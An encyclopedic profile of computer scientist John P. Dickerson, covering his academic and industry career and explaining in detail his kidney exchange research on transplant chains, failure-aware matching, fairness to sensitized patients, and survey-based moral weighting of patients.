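# John P. Dickerson: kidney exchange, human values in algorithms, and the monitoring of deployed AI

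## Career, collaborators and honours

John P. Dickerson is an American computer scientist who works across computer science and economics. He wrote his doctorate on kidney exchange at Carnegie Mellon University and then became a professor at the University of Maryland. He co-founded Arthur, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems in use, and in March 2025 he took over as chief executive of Mozilla.ai, an open-source AI company started with funding from the Mozilla Foundation. His research is of interest largely because some of it was put into practice. As a student he helped write the software that ran a national organ exchange, where choosing what to maximise also means choosing which patients get a kidney. He later studied whose moral judgments should guide that choice, and at Arthur he worked on how to check an AI system after its release.

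A kidney exchange is a programme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap those donors. Each patient and their donor form a patient-donor pair. Suppose Ann's husband can give to Bob, Bob's sister can give to Carla, and Carla's son can give to Ann. These three pairs form a cycle, a closed loop in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. A chain starts with a donor who asks for nothing in return. If such a donor gives to Ann, her husband can still give to Bob and Bob's sister to Carla, even if Carla's son is not a match for Ann. Carla's son can then give to someone else.

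### Maryland, Carnegie Mellon and Maryland again

Dickerson holds bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science from the University of Maryland, according to his Mozilla biography. His University of Maryland profile dates his undergraduate degree to 2008. He then joined the Electronic Marketplaces Lab at Carnegie Mellon, run by Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist who designs markets and the algorithms that run them.

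He spent much of his time there on the kidney exchange of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a US non-profit. Facebook's profile of him as a 2015 research fellow, *John Dickerson*, described him as the lead graduate student on the algorithms and software behind that exchange, which then included more than 143 transplant centres. Surgeons, transplant centres, ethicists, economists and lawyers all had a say in what the software should do, and he had to turn their views into a model that a computer could solve.

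The claim that this work set policy has grown broader in successive biographies of Dickerson. According to the University of Maryland's *Featured Faculty* profile, it "set policy at the UNOS nationwide kidney exchange"; according to Mozilla's later version, it set policy across the United States. The Maryland wording is safer, because UNOS runs one of several American kidney exchanges. The two texts are otherwise so similar, nearly word for word in places, that they count as a single source.

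He proposed his thesis in September 2015 and defended it on 26 August 2016. The thesis, listed in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *John Paul Dickerson* entry as *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Matching and Barter Exchange*, deals with how to choose transplants when some planned ones will fall through, some patients are much harder to match than others, and the pool keeps changing. Sandholm chaired the committee. The other members were Avrim Blum, Zico Kolter, Ariel Procaccia and two from outside: Craig Boutilier, of Google and the University of Toronto, and Alvin Roth of Stanford, who had shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for work on matching and market design.

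That autumn Dickerson became an assistant professor of computer science at Maryland, where he also held a post at the Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). He received tenure sometime between January 2021, when he was still an assistant professor, and his departure for Mozilla.ai.

### Two jobs at once

From 2019 Dickerson was also chief scientist of Arthur, a post he held both before and after he got tenure. The University of Maryland introduced him as an assistant professor "as well as Chief Scientist of Arthur AI" in a profile that mentions an award announced in January 2021. On his homepage, which survives in an undated copy on another site, he called himself a tenured professor and Arthur's chief scientist in the same paragraph, and added that he was "currently focusing on growing Arthur". Some press accounts wrongly put the professorship and the Arthur post one after the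 other. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), for example, placed the tenured professorship before Arthur.

According to Mozilla, Arthur grew to more than 50 employees during his time there and raised $55 million from its seed round through its Series B. His university lab remained active during this period, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists ten people who finished doctorates under him, all between 2019 and 2023.

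It is less clear whether he resigned from the faculty in 2025 or 2026. Maryland's computer science department still listed him as an associate professor on 17 November 2025, and UMIACS's *John Dickerson* profile did so on 7 January 2026. These listings are weak evidence that he was still teaching, because university web pages are often out of date and a professor on leave keeps his title. In August 2025 he was already speaking of university life as behind him, telling SiliconANGLE that he missed parts of it but that "the place to be if you're in AI right now is industry". By June 2026 his Mozilla biography described him as a former professor.

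### Mozilla.ai, and the change in 2026

The Mozilla Foundation set up Mozilla.ai in 2023 with $30 million. Mozilla said in a blog post that it hoped to find a permanent chief executive for the company by the end of the year. Dickerson started in the job in mid-March 2025. He told SiliconANGLE that Mozilla.ai had begun as something close to a pure research lab, and that his task was to make it a business with revenue and outside investors so that it no longer relied solely on the foundation's money. He planned to release its first commercial product that October and to raise a Series A round, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture investors, in early 2026.

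Mozilla listed Dickerson as chief executive of Mozilla.ai on its leadership page on 23 June 2026. Two weeks later the company's blog carried an essay under his name, *The Control Layer* (Dickerson 2026), which described Mozilla.ai's products as things "we" were building. By 11 November Mozilla had removed him from the leadership page and listed nobody else there as head of Mozilla.ai. On 6 December Mozilla listed the company's leadership team as Sally Coome, chief of staff, and Alejandro Gonzalez, vice president of engineering, with no chief executive. Mozilla gave no explanation on either page, and the job itself may have changed hands at a different time from the listing.

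### The Maryland lab

Dickerson's lab at Maryland studied how to design incentives and rules for systems in which many people pursue their own aims. According to Mozilla, the lab produced 16 doctoral graduates and brought in more than $10 million from industry and six federal bodies: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency, and the research agencies DARPA and ARPA-E. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only ten graduates, but it relies on submissions, so the gap is no reason to doubt Mozilla's figure.

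An early grant to Dickerson shows the lab's programme most clearly. On 22 January 2019 the university announced his NSF CAREER award, which supports junior faculty who combine research with teaching. UMIACS's *Dickerson Receives NSF CAREER Award to Improve Market Systems Using AI* (2019) put the expected total at $550,000 over five years, about a twentieth of what the lab eventually raised.

The project was about matching markets, in which price alone cannot decide who gets what. Kidneys are the clearest example, since US law forbids buying them. School places, medical residencies, public housing and refugee placements similarly have to be allocated by rules that take account of what people want, what they need and what is available.

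UMIACS described three lines of research, and each has a direct counterpart in kidney exchange:

- **Deciding before the data are in.** An exchange has to commit itself to a set of transplants before it has the results of the last compatibility tests. A plan that looks best on paper can therefore deliver fewer transplants than a more cautious one.
- **Fairness against efficiency, over time.** A rule that simply maximises the number of transplants tends to pass over patients who can accept very few donors. The pool changes as pairs come and go, so the rule also has to weigh a transplant today against a better match that may turn up next month.
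- **Human value judgments.** An algorithm needs some statement of what counts as a good outcome, and mathematics does not supply one. Dickerson proposed to build people's judgments into the automated system.

Dickerson's thesis had dealt mainly with uncertainty, fairness and change over time. It had also allowed experts to set the overall goal and included a model for liver exchange. The grant added markets outside medicine. Dickerson planned to lay the groundwork for a new way of matching computer science graduates with faculty and postdoctoral jobs, start work on systems to promote diversity in university admissions and technical hiring, and release the resulting software as open source. These aims, set at the start of the grant, are good evidence of what he thought the field needed, but not of how much he achieved.

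Outside the grant, Dickerson worked on blood donation, mainly through a visiting research position at Facebook (now Meta), which had earlier paid for part of his doctorate. Blood donation, like kidney donation, relies largely on goodwill, so a matching system has to bring donors and recipients together without much help from price. According to his biographies, his game-theoretic models for counter-terrorism and negotiation have been deployed, and he has worked for startups on markets such as online advertising. He built the first allocation and pricing products at one of these startups, Optimized Markets. He also co-wrote a book on data mining that came out of the counter-terrorism research.

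At Maryland he also helped start Rising Stars in Machine Learning, a seminar series for women early in their research careers, according to UMIACS's *IEEE Intelligent Systems Names Dickerson One of “AI’s 10 to Watch”* (2021).

### Main collaborators

Five researchers stand for the main strands of his academic work.

| Collaborator | Subject of the work with Dickerson |
|---|---|
| Tuomas Sandholm | Kidney exchange: the algorithms and software for UNOS. Sandholm was also his doctoral adviser |
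| Ariel Procaccia | Kidney exchange: planned transplants that fail, and fairness to patients who are hard to match |
| Vincent Conitzer | How to put people's moral judgments into a kidney exchange algorithm |
| Aravind Srinivasan | Online matching, in which an algorithm must match each arrival before it sees the next; fair clustering, which sorts data into groups under a fairness constraint |
| Tom Goldstein | Auctions whose rules a neural network learns from data; the robustness of machine learning models when their inputs change |

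### Honours

In 2014 the trade publication HPCwire gave its prize for the best data-intensive application to Dickerson's kidney exchange project with the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, in a tie with IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Of his honours, this is the one most closely linked to a working system. Most of the others are fellowships and early-career prizes, which reward promise as much as results. For the IEEE list, a committee drawn from the journal's editorial and advisory boards chose ten young AI researchers, considering reputation, endorsements and diversity as well as scientific quality.

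- **2012–2015:** National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) Fellowship
- **2014:** HPCwire award, "Best Data-Intensive Application" (tied)
- **2015–2017:** Facebook Fellowship
- **2016:** Siebel Scholarship
- **2019:** NSF CAREER award
- **2019:** Google Faculty Research Award
- **2020:** Graduate Faculty Mentor of the Year, University of Maryland
- **January 2021 (announced):** "AI's 10 to Watch", *IEEE Intelligent Systems*

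## Doctoral work: choosing which transplants to carry out

Each time a kidney exchange runs a match, it must choose which possible transplants to carry out, a step called clearing. The pool usually contains many overlapping cycles and chains. Each donor can give only one kidney, so choosing one cycle rules out every other cycle or chain that includes any of the same pairs. Dickerson's doctoral papers start from a standard mathematical version of this choice and change what the computer maximises.

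### The clearing problem

Draw each patient-donor pair as a point, and draw an arrow from Ann's pair to Bob's if Ann's husband could give to Bob. Each arrow has an edge weight, the number that says how much the algorithm values that transplant. Cycles are then loops of arrows, and chains are paths that start at an altruistic donor. Write w(c) for the total weight of the arrows in a cycle or chain c, and let x(c) be 1 if the exchange carries c out and 0 if it does not. The problem is then:

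> maximise the sum of w(c) · x(c) over all permitted cycles and chains c,
>
> such that, for each pair and each altruistic donor, the values x(c) of all cycles and chains containing them add up to at most 1.

If every weight is 1, the sum simply counts transplants.

Cycles have to be short because donors can back out, and most countries forbid contracts for organs. If Ann's husband gave to Bob first and Bob's sister then backed out, Ann would have no kidney and no donor left to offer. Surgeons therefore carry out all the operations in a cycle at once. UNOS limits cycles to three pairs, which already require six simultaneous operations. Chains can run one step at a time, because if a donor backs out, the pairs further along lose a hoped-for transplant but still have their own donors.

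The limit on length also makes the problem hard. Fast algorithms exist if cycles can include only two pairs or can be any length, but with a limit of three the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to find the best plan quickly as the pool grows. The number of variables adds to the difficulty. A simulated pool of 5,000 pairs contained nearly half a billion permitted cycles, even without chains.

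David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm presented a practical way round this in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (2007). Their program starts with a small selection of cycles, solves the problem for those alone, and uses the answer to assign a value to each pair. It then looks for a missing cycle worth more than the combined value of its pairs. If it finds one, it adds the cycle and solves again; if none exists, the cycles it left out cannot improve the answer. It combines this with a search over the yes-or-no choices. The method found the best plan for pools of 10,000 patients, the projected size of a mature national exchange. In *Robust Dynamic Optimization with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2014), Dickerson credited it as the first algorithm to work at scale and described his own research as an extension of it. The 2007 version did not handle long chains, and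 once these were included, the software could manage only about 200 patients.

### How long should a chain be?

When UNOS began using chains in May 2011, it needed a limit on how long the software could make them. In *Optimizing Kidney Exchange with Transplant Chains*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2012) proved that short chains are enough in a large pool, but showed that they were not enough in the pool UNOS actually had.

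The theorem counts every transplant in a chain, including a final one to someone on the deceased-donor waiting list. It assumes that tissue type rules out fewer than two in five donors whose blood type is suitable, and that O is the most common blood type, followed by A, B and AB, with O less than one and a half times as common as A. Under these assumptions, as the pool grows, it becomes almost certain that some best possible plan uses no cycle or chain longer than three.

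This is because a chain soon runs out of useful blood types. Type O kidneys suit patients of every blood type, type A kidneys suit A and AB patients, and AB kidneys suit only AB patients. Suppose an altruistic type O donor gives to an O patient whose own donor is type A, and the type A donor then gives to an A patient whose donor is type AB. The chain has now helped two pairs that are hard to match, and the AB donor at the end cannot help a third. Tissue type could still prevent a transplant, but in a very large pool each donor has so many possible recipients that some will be suitable.

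The researchers then took the UNOS match runs of June and July 2011 and varied the maximum chain length from 1 to 20. The number of patients matched kept rising up to length 9 in June and 10 in July. Long chains matched 1.77 times as many patients as three-pair cycles alone in June, and 2.55 times as many in July. With the edge weights UNOS actually used, longer chains kept helping up to length 13 in June and 12 in July. Two match runs are a small sample, but the researchers noted that another group had independently found similar results in other data.

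Edge weights cannot explain the conflict, because long chains also helped when every transplant counted equally. Pool size explains part of it. In simulated pools of 256 pairs with one or five altruistic donors, chains of four or five gave no benefit over chains of three. The rest is explained by the UNOS pool's patients, who were mostly highly sensitized, with antibodies that rule out most donors, because regional exchanges had already matched the easier cases. Chains help in such a pool because they don't have to close, and closing a cycle through a highly sensitized patient is difficult.

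Itai Ashlagi, David Gamarnik and Alvin Roth had a rival model in which compatible donors become rarer as the pool grows and longer chains keep helping. Dickerson and his co-authors thought its assumptions hard to justify, and expected the UNOS pool to look more like their own model as it grew. The pool had not done so by December 2018, when Dickerson (2018), in the lecture *Increasing Access to Organs Through Market Design & Optimization*, still put the share of highly sensitized patients in kidney exchanges at more than 60%. By then he, Procaccia and Sandholm had used a version of the rival model in their work on failed transplants.

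### Planning for transplants that fall through

Most of the transplants an exchange plans never happen. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019), the journal version of a 2013 conference paper, reported that 93% of the transplants UNOS planned between October 2010 and November 2012 failed before surgery. In 16% of all planned transplants, a late blood test called the crossmatch showed that the patient would reject the kidney. Another 28% failed for other reasons, such as illness or a transplant from elsewhere. The remaining 49% had no known problem of their own and failed only because another transplant in the same cycle or chain had failed. UNOS later put the overall failure rate at about 85%, according to *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* (2020).

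The researchers gave each possible transplant a probability of success, q, and maximised the expected number of transplants. A cycle goes ahead only if all its transplants can, so its expected value is their total weight multiplied by the product of their success probabilities. In a chain, the transplants before the first failure still take place. If every transplant has a weight of 1 and the same q, a three-step chain has an expected value of q + q² + q³.

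| Plan | Transplants planned | Expected if q = 0.7 | Expected if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pair cycle | 2 | 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 | 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Three-pair cycle | 3 | 3 × 0.343 = 1.03 | 3 × 0.027 = 0.08 |
| Three-step chain | 3 | 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 1.53 | 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 0.42 |

Software that ignores failure always chooses the three-pair cycle over the two-pair one. That choice is only just right at q = 0.7, and it is wrong when q is below two-thirds. The right-hand column is closer to reality. About 30% of the UNOS crossmatches with a known result came back clear, and the researchers considered even that optimistic as a success rate because it leaves out every other cause of failure.

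They also proved that, in a large pool of highly sensitized patients, the plan with the most transplants always yields fewer expected transplants than the best plan. Suppose one altruistic donor can start a chain through five pairs, and another can give either to a sixth pair or to the third pair in that chain. The largest plan covers all six pairs and, at q = 0.3, yields 0.73 expected transplants. A better plan stops the first chain after two pairs, has the second donor start a chain from the third pair through the fifth, and leaves out the sixth. It has only five planned transplants but yields 0.81, because the long chain would probably have broken before it reached the third pair. Large sparse pools contain many such arrangements, so the loss grows in proportion to the pool's size.

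The old software would give wrong answers if each edge weight were simply multiplied by its success probability, because a transplant late in a chain is worth less than the same transplant at the start. *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016), which Dickerson co-wrote, later included this effect of position in a more compact model. The failure-aware program instead saves time by dropping chains early if no extension could make them worth using. If a chain has probability P of running to its current end, and q is the best success rate among the remaining transplants, then no extension, however long, can add more than P × q/(1 − q). In tests with a one-hour limit, the program solved 107 of 128 simulated pools of 500 pairs, compared with one pool without this shortcut.

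To measure the benefit, the researchers replayed 161 UNOS match runs from October 2010 to November 2014. They used the real pools but had to assume the failure rates, since nobody knew each transplant's true chance of success. When every transplant had a 70% chance of failing, the approach raised the average from 0.52 to 0.67 expected transplants per run, a gain of 29%. When a quarter of the transplants were fairly safe and the rest very risky, the average rose from 0.51 to 1.89, because the program could pick out the safe ones. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, announced in *Even with the latest innovations in kidney exchange most planned transplants cannot actually be carried out* that the approach "can roughly double success rates". That figure matches one set of simulations of an exchange over 24 weeks, but neither of the replays.

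The smaller gain requires only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate was 70%, any single estimate between 40% and 90% did as well as the correct one. The near-fourfold gain, however, depends on knowing which transplants are risky. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022) argues that the data are too limited to yield failure probabilities that would hold across most exchanges, and proposes planning for the worst case within set limits. But *Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* had already pointed out that the worst case in kidney exchange is often that every transplant fails, so planning for it gives little guidance on which plan to prefer.

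An exchange can also run some of the tests before it chooses which transplants to carry out. In *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020), screening about ten potential transplants more than doubled the value of the final match in experiments on simulated and UNOS data. Pre-screening is probably easier to adopt because the exchange does not have to change its matching rules.

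### Matching now or waiting

Even a plan that allows for failure can use up a donor who would have done more good next month. At each run, exchanges make the best match they can from the current pool, without considering future runs. Hard-to-match patients gradually build up in the pool, while donors who might have helped them go to others.

Simulating many possible futures before each decision takes too much computing for a large exchange. In *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2012), Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm ran the simulations in advance and used them to learn a "potential" for each kind of pair or donor, an estimate of how useful it would be to keep in the pool. At each run, the software takes the value of each cycle or chain, subtracts the potentials of the pairs and donors it would use, and then clears the pool in the ordinary way. Suppose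 a two-pair cycle is worth 2 and its pairs have potentials of 0.2 and 0.9. Its adjusted value is 0.9, so it ranks below another two-pair cycle whose potentials add up to 0.3. If the potentials add up to more than 2, the exchange does better to wait.

In experiments, this method matched more patients than myopic clearing and handled exchanges orders of magnitude larger than the previous forward-looking method could. The potentials depend on the accuracy of the simulated future they come from, so a change in who joins the exchange could make them misleading. Dickerson later built the method into FutureMatch, a system that starts from goals set by experts. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies potentials to allocating donor hearts and reports that the resulting policy significantly outperforms earlier approaches on real data.

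### The price of fairness

Highly sensitized patients, the ones a rule that maximises transplants tends to pass over, made up roughly 60% of the UNOS pool but only 17% of adults on the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, asked how much it would cost to favour them. They defined the price of fairness as the share of total value lost by switching to the fair rule:

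> price of fairness = (value of the best plan − value of the fair plan) / value of the best plan

They tested the strictest rule they could, which matches as many highly sensitized patients as possible before considering anyone else. In a large simulated pool without chains, they proved that this rule reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. With the American mix of blood types, the limit is about 1.5%. The loss is so small because nearly all of it comes from one rare kind of pair, an O patient with an AB donor. Matching such a pair means leaving out one other pair. The remaining highly sensitized patients can be included in the best plan with almost no loss of transplants.

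On 73 real UNOS match runs the average loss was higher, at 4.1% of the patients matched, or about half a patient per run. Roughly half the runs lost nothing, but the worst lost a third of its matches. When the researchers accounted for transplants that were very likely to fail, a few runs lost nearly all their expected value, because the strict rule forced the software to choose those transplants. The theorem again applies to a pool much larger and better connected than the one UNOS had.

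They also tried a gentler rule, which multiplies the edge weight of every transplant to a highly sensitized patient by 1 + β. At β = 0.5, such a transplant counts 1.5 times as much as it otherwise would. The rule was close to existing practice, since UNOS already gave these patients extra points, and it needed no change to the solver.

*Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* considers failure and fairness together. Planning for failure can be unfair to sensitized patients if their transplants fail more often, as they did at another American exchange, the Alliance for Paired Donation, though not in UNOS's data. The researchers simulated 24 rounds of matching with patients drawn from UNOS's records and failure rates from the Alliance. With no extra weight for sensitized patients, planning for failure raised total transplants by 0 to 7% but cut transplants to highly sensitized patients by 15 to 40%.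 At β = 2, the change in the total ranged from a loss of about 1% to a gain of 4%, and highly sensitized patients received 1 to 19% more transplants than under the existing method. These gains are much smaller than the headline figures, but they come from the more demanding test and are a good reason to adopt the two changes together.

### What UNOS adopted

Dickerson's biographies credit this research with setting policy at UNOS. The best evidence for its influence there concerns the software. According to the 2012 paper on chains, the UNOS exchange used the Carnegie Mellon group's algorithms and code from its launch in October 2010. A 2013 abstract for transplant professionals, *Results about, and Algorithms For, Robust Probabilistic Kidney Exchange Matching*, repeated the claim. In the 2019 paper, the researchers wrote that they still maintained the code, which they described as the 2007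 algorithm with "enhancements and generalizations by Dickerson and Sandholm". Dickerson therefore improved and helped run a system whose core others had developed.

UNOS used to let a chain started by a type O altruistic donor go ahead only if it could reach at least five transplants, so as not to waste a valuable donor on a short chain. In the 2012 simulations this rule often backfired, because donors left the exchange while they waited. In a footnote to the published paper, dated June 2012, Dickerson and colleagues reported that UNOS had dropped the rule since the paper's acceptance and that their results "were the reason for this change in policy". The evidence that their results caused the change is their own statement.

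Other people confirm the collaboration but not that claim. Roth, who was about to sit on Dickerson's thesis committee, wrote in his blog post *John Dickerson proposes* (2015) that Dickerson had been working on kidney exchange through the UNOS programme. Sandholm's publication list, which Roth posted as *Sandholm on kidney exchange* (2015), includes a 2013 talk on tuning the national programme's algorithm. Sandholm wrote the talk with UNOS staff and others, but Dickerson was not an author.

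The more ambitious ideas had made less progress. In his December 2018 lecture, Dickerson described failure-aware matching as "under discussion for implementation at UNOS", five years after the first paper on it, and said that UNOS used FutureMatch for policy recommendations. By then the exchange covered more than 155 transplant centres, roughly 69% of those in the country, and competed for patients with the National Kidney Registry, the Alliance for Paired Donation and hospitals' own programmes. The phrase "set policy" is fair for the rule on short chains, if the footnote is right, but too broad for the exchange as a whole. A committee of medical professionals chose the edge weights, which determined which patients the software would prioritise.

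## Putting human moral judgments into the algorithm

A solver can find the plan with the highest total weight, but people have to set the weights. If Bob and Carla could each take the same kidney, and the exchange can carry out the same number of transplants either way, somebody has to decide in advance whose transplant counts for more. At UNOS, a committee does this by awarding points, which have depended partly on which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient once donated an organ. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) describe this way of setting weights as often opaque and ad hoc.

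Dickerson helped develop two alternatives. In one, experts choose an overall goal and the computer derives the weights from it. In the other, members of the public choose between patients and a statistical model turns their choices into weights.

### Experts choose the goal

Dickerson and Sandholm (2015), in *FutureMatch*, started from the experts. Their system works in four steps:

1. Experts state a goal, such as keeping transplanted kidneys working for as long as possible.
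2. The system estimates how well each possible transplant would serve that goal, using records of every live-donor kidney transplant in the United States since 1987.
3. As in the 2012 work, it learns a potential for each kind of pair or donor, using features such as blood type.
4. It turns these estimates into edge weights, allows for transplants that may fail, and clears the pool.

People choose only the goal. Dickerson and Sandholm left the computer to work out how to reach it because, in their experience, people are bad at that.

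On UNOS data, FutureMatch did better than myopic clearing at whichever goal it was given. Even when set to favour equity, it was more efficient than the myopic method, which was optimised for efficiency. In those tests, planning ahead gained more efficiency than favouring equity lost. A separate group, Carvalho, Caulfield and colleagues, later found something similar in Canada. In *Penalties and Rewards for Fair Learning in Paired Kidney Exchange Programs* (2023), they used a full-scale simulation of the Canadian programme to learn weights in advance with fairness as the aim, and these improved on running the same fixed algorithm each time.

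Both results come from simulation, and neither helps anyone choose the goal. Making kidneys last, for example, would probably favour younger and healthier patients, so it is not a purely medical aim. In FutureMatch, experts choose the goal explicitly.

### The public compares patients

Freedman and Schaich Borg worked with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Dickerson and Vincent Conitzer on a way to ask the public instead. They ran their surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They published the study at a conference in April 2018 and in a journal in 2020.

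In the first survey, 100 people each named four patient attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and removed anything UNOS already used, such as medical compatibility. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Aspects of health that people can influence, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Support then dropped sharply, to 18 mentions for having dependents and 9 for a criminal record, so the researchers kept only the top three. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

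The researchers then gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

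To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If patient A has score a and patient B has score b, then:

> probability that a person chooses A over B = a / (a + b)

If A has a score of 3 and B has a score of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 30 and 10 give the same prediction. The model cannot always match the results exactly. Suppose 63 out of 100 people choose Ann over Bob, 72 choose Ann over Carla, and 58 choose Bob over Carla. The best-fitting scores are 1 for Ann, 0.57 for Bob and 0.40 for Carla, which predict 64, 71 and 59.

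| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
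| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

By these scores, about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, but this does not mean they think saving the first is four times as important. If everyone thought one patient only slightly more deserving than another, the vote would be unanimous and the ratio between the patients' scores would be enormous.

### Breaking ties

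Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Survey respondents had not said whether two young, healthy patients should come before three older ones, so the scores could not justify giving up a transplant. The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, by setting every edge weight to 1. It then solves the problem again, maximising the total score of the patients who get a kidney while still requiring at least Q transplants.

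Suppose the pool holds one type A patient with a type B donor, and two type B patients who each have a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. The original software might choose either swap, depending on how the solver works. The adapted version chooses the type B patient with the higher score.

This change had a large effect on individual patients. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but with them the top three kinds in the table did substantially better and the bottom three substantially worse. The scores led the algorithm to match young, healthy patients who rarely drank nearly twice as often as older heavy drinkers with cancer in remission.

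Nearly all of this effect was on pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match by blood type. Other pairs found a match at about the same high rate under either version. The patients who lost out from the tie-breaking were therefore ones who already had trouble finding a kidney.

The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. That makes sense if most ties are a choice between one patient and another, because then only the order of their scores matters. However, the simulation optimistically assumed that half of all planned transplants would go ahead, a far higher share than at UNOS. The researchers expected the same pattern in real data but had not tested this.

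One objection is that the people surveyed were neither patients nor clinicians. They varied widely in age, education and politics, but they spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, or at most 15 seconds on each choice between two lives. Freedman and colleagues agreed that nobody should use their weights in a real exchange. They called the study a proof of concept and wanted patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part in any real version. Experts would advise on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also doubted that clinicians should decide everything, since medical training is not much help in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. This is a good defense of the method, but it means that the scores in the table have no authority of their own.

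No exchange appears to have adopted weights learned from such a survey. FutureMatch came closer to being used. The researchers tested it on UNOS data and based policy recommendations on the results, according to the thesis announcement in *John Dickerson proposes*. A committee still set the weights at UNOS.

### When people would rather not choose

Everyone in the 2016–2017 survey had to pick one of the two patients. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, including Dickerson and Conitzer, gave some people a third option, "flip a coin".

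Their first study used 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin, which they did in 30% of their answers. In the forced group, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the other group, that patient's share was 89% with the coin flips left out and 77% with them split evenly between the two patients. Neither method predicted the forced group's answers, though one of them should have if people flip a coin only when they have no preference between the patients, as researchers often assume.

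Whether a survey lets people choose a coin flip can change who gets a kidney. If two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people who have to choose between them overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they can. A survey without that option therefore records a strong preference against a patient for one extra drink, although most people would rather treat the two alike.

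The researchers then tried to model why people flip the coin. In each model, a person gives each patient a value, u, based on the patient's age, drinking and dependents. If people flip a coin when the patients seem about equal, the probabilities are:

> choose A: e^(u(A) − u(B)) / T
>
> choose B: e^(u(B) − u(A)) / T
>
> flip a coin: e^λ / T

T is the sum of the three numerators, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and λ measures how readily the person chooses to flip a coin. With λ = 0.5, the chance of a coin flip is 45% if the two values differ by 0.2 and 18% if they differ by 2. The other models replace the coin's score with one that rises when, for example, both patients have a strong claim.

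In the second study, 132 people each compared 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated attributes, with the option of flipping a coin. Another 132 saw the same pairs without that option. The researchers set aside 26 people in the first group who never used the coin. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half.

| Model of when a person flips a coin | People it fitted best, out of 106 |
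|---|---|
| The patients seem about equal | 29 |
| Both patients have a strong claim | 22 |
| One patient has a much stronger claim | 11 |
| Neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 |
| Standard choice model | 5 |
| Random answers | 1 |
| Neural network, which gives no reason | 30 |

No single reason fitted everyone. The counts are weak evidence about any one person, because each model had only 20 answers to learn from and the leading models predicted almost equally well. The neural network fitted some people closely, but for the typical person it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing. When the researchers modelled a group of 20 people, about the size of a committee, the simple models also beat the network. The network did best only when it learned from 100 people.

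### Whether a score can capture moral judgment

Averaging also hides disagreement. In the first table, a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks won 56% of comparisons and gets a single score, as if everyone had roughly the same view. McElfresh and colleagues tested one way to keep the differences. They fit a separate model to each person, then answered each new question by picking one of those people at random and predicting that person's choice. With data from 100 people, this did slightly worse than one shared model of the whole group. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the Duke University group's survey data and a statistical model that economists had developed for the car market, where buyers also want different things. Methods like these can represent disagreement, but an exchange still has to carry out one plan, so somebody must decide whether the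 majority should always win.

Freedman and colleagues also acknowledged that even one person's moral judgments are inconsistent, so people may give a different answer if asked again. Their simulations partly address this, because small changes in the scores matter only if they change the order. The order is most likely to change in the middle of the table, where a young heavy drinker and an older light drinker, both otherwise healthy, are only seven points apart. Letting people flip a coin should also help, because it removes some of the answers that people gave only because they had to.

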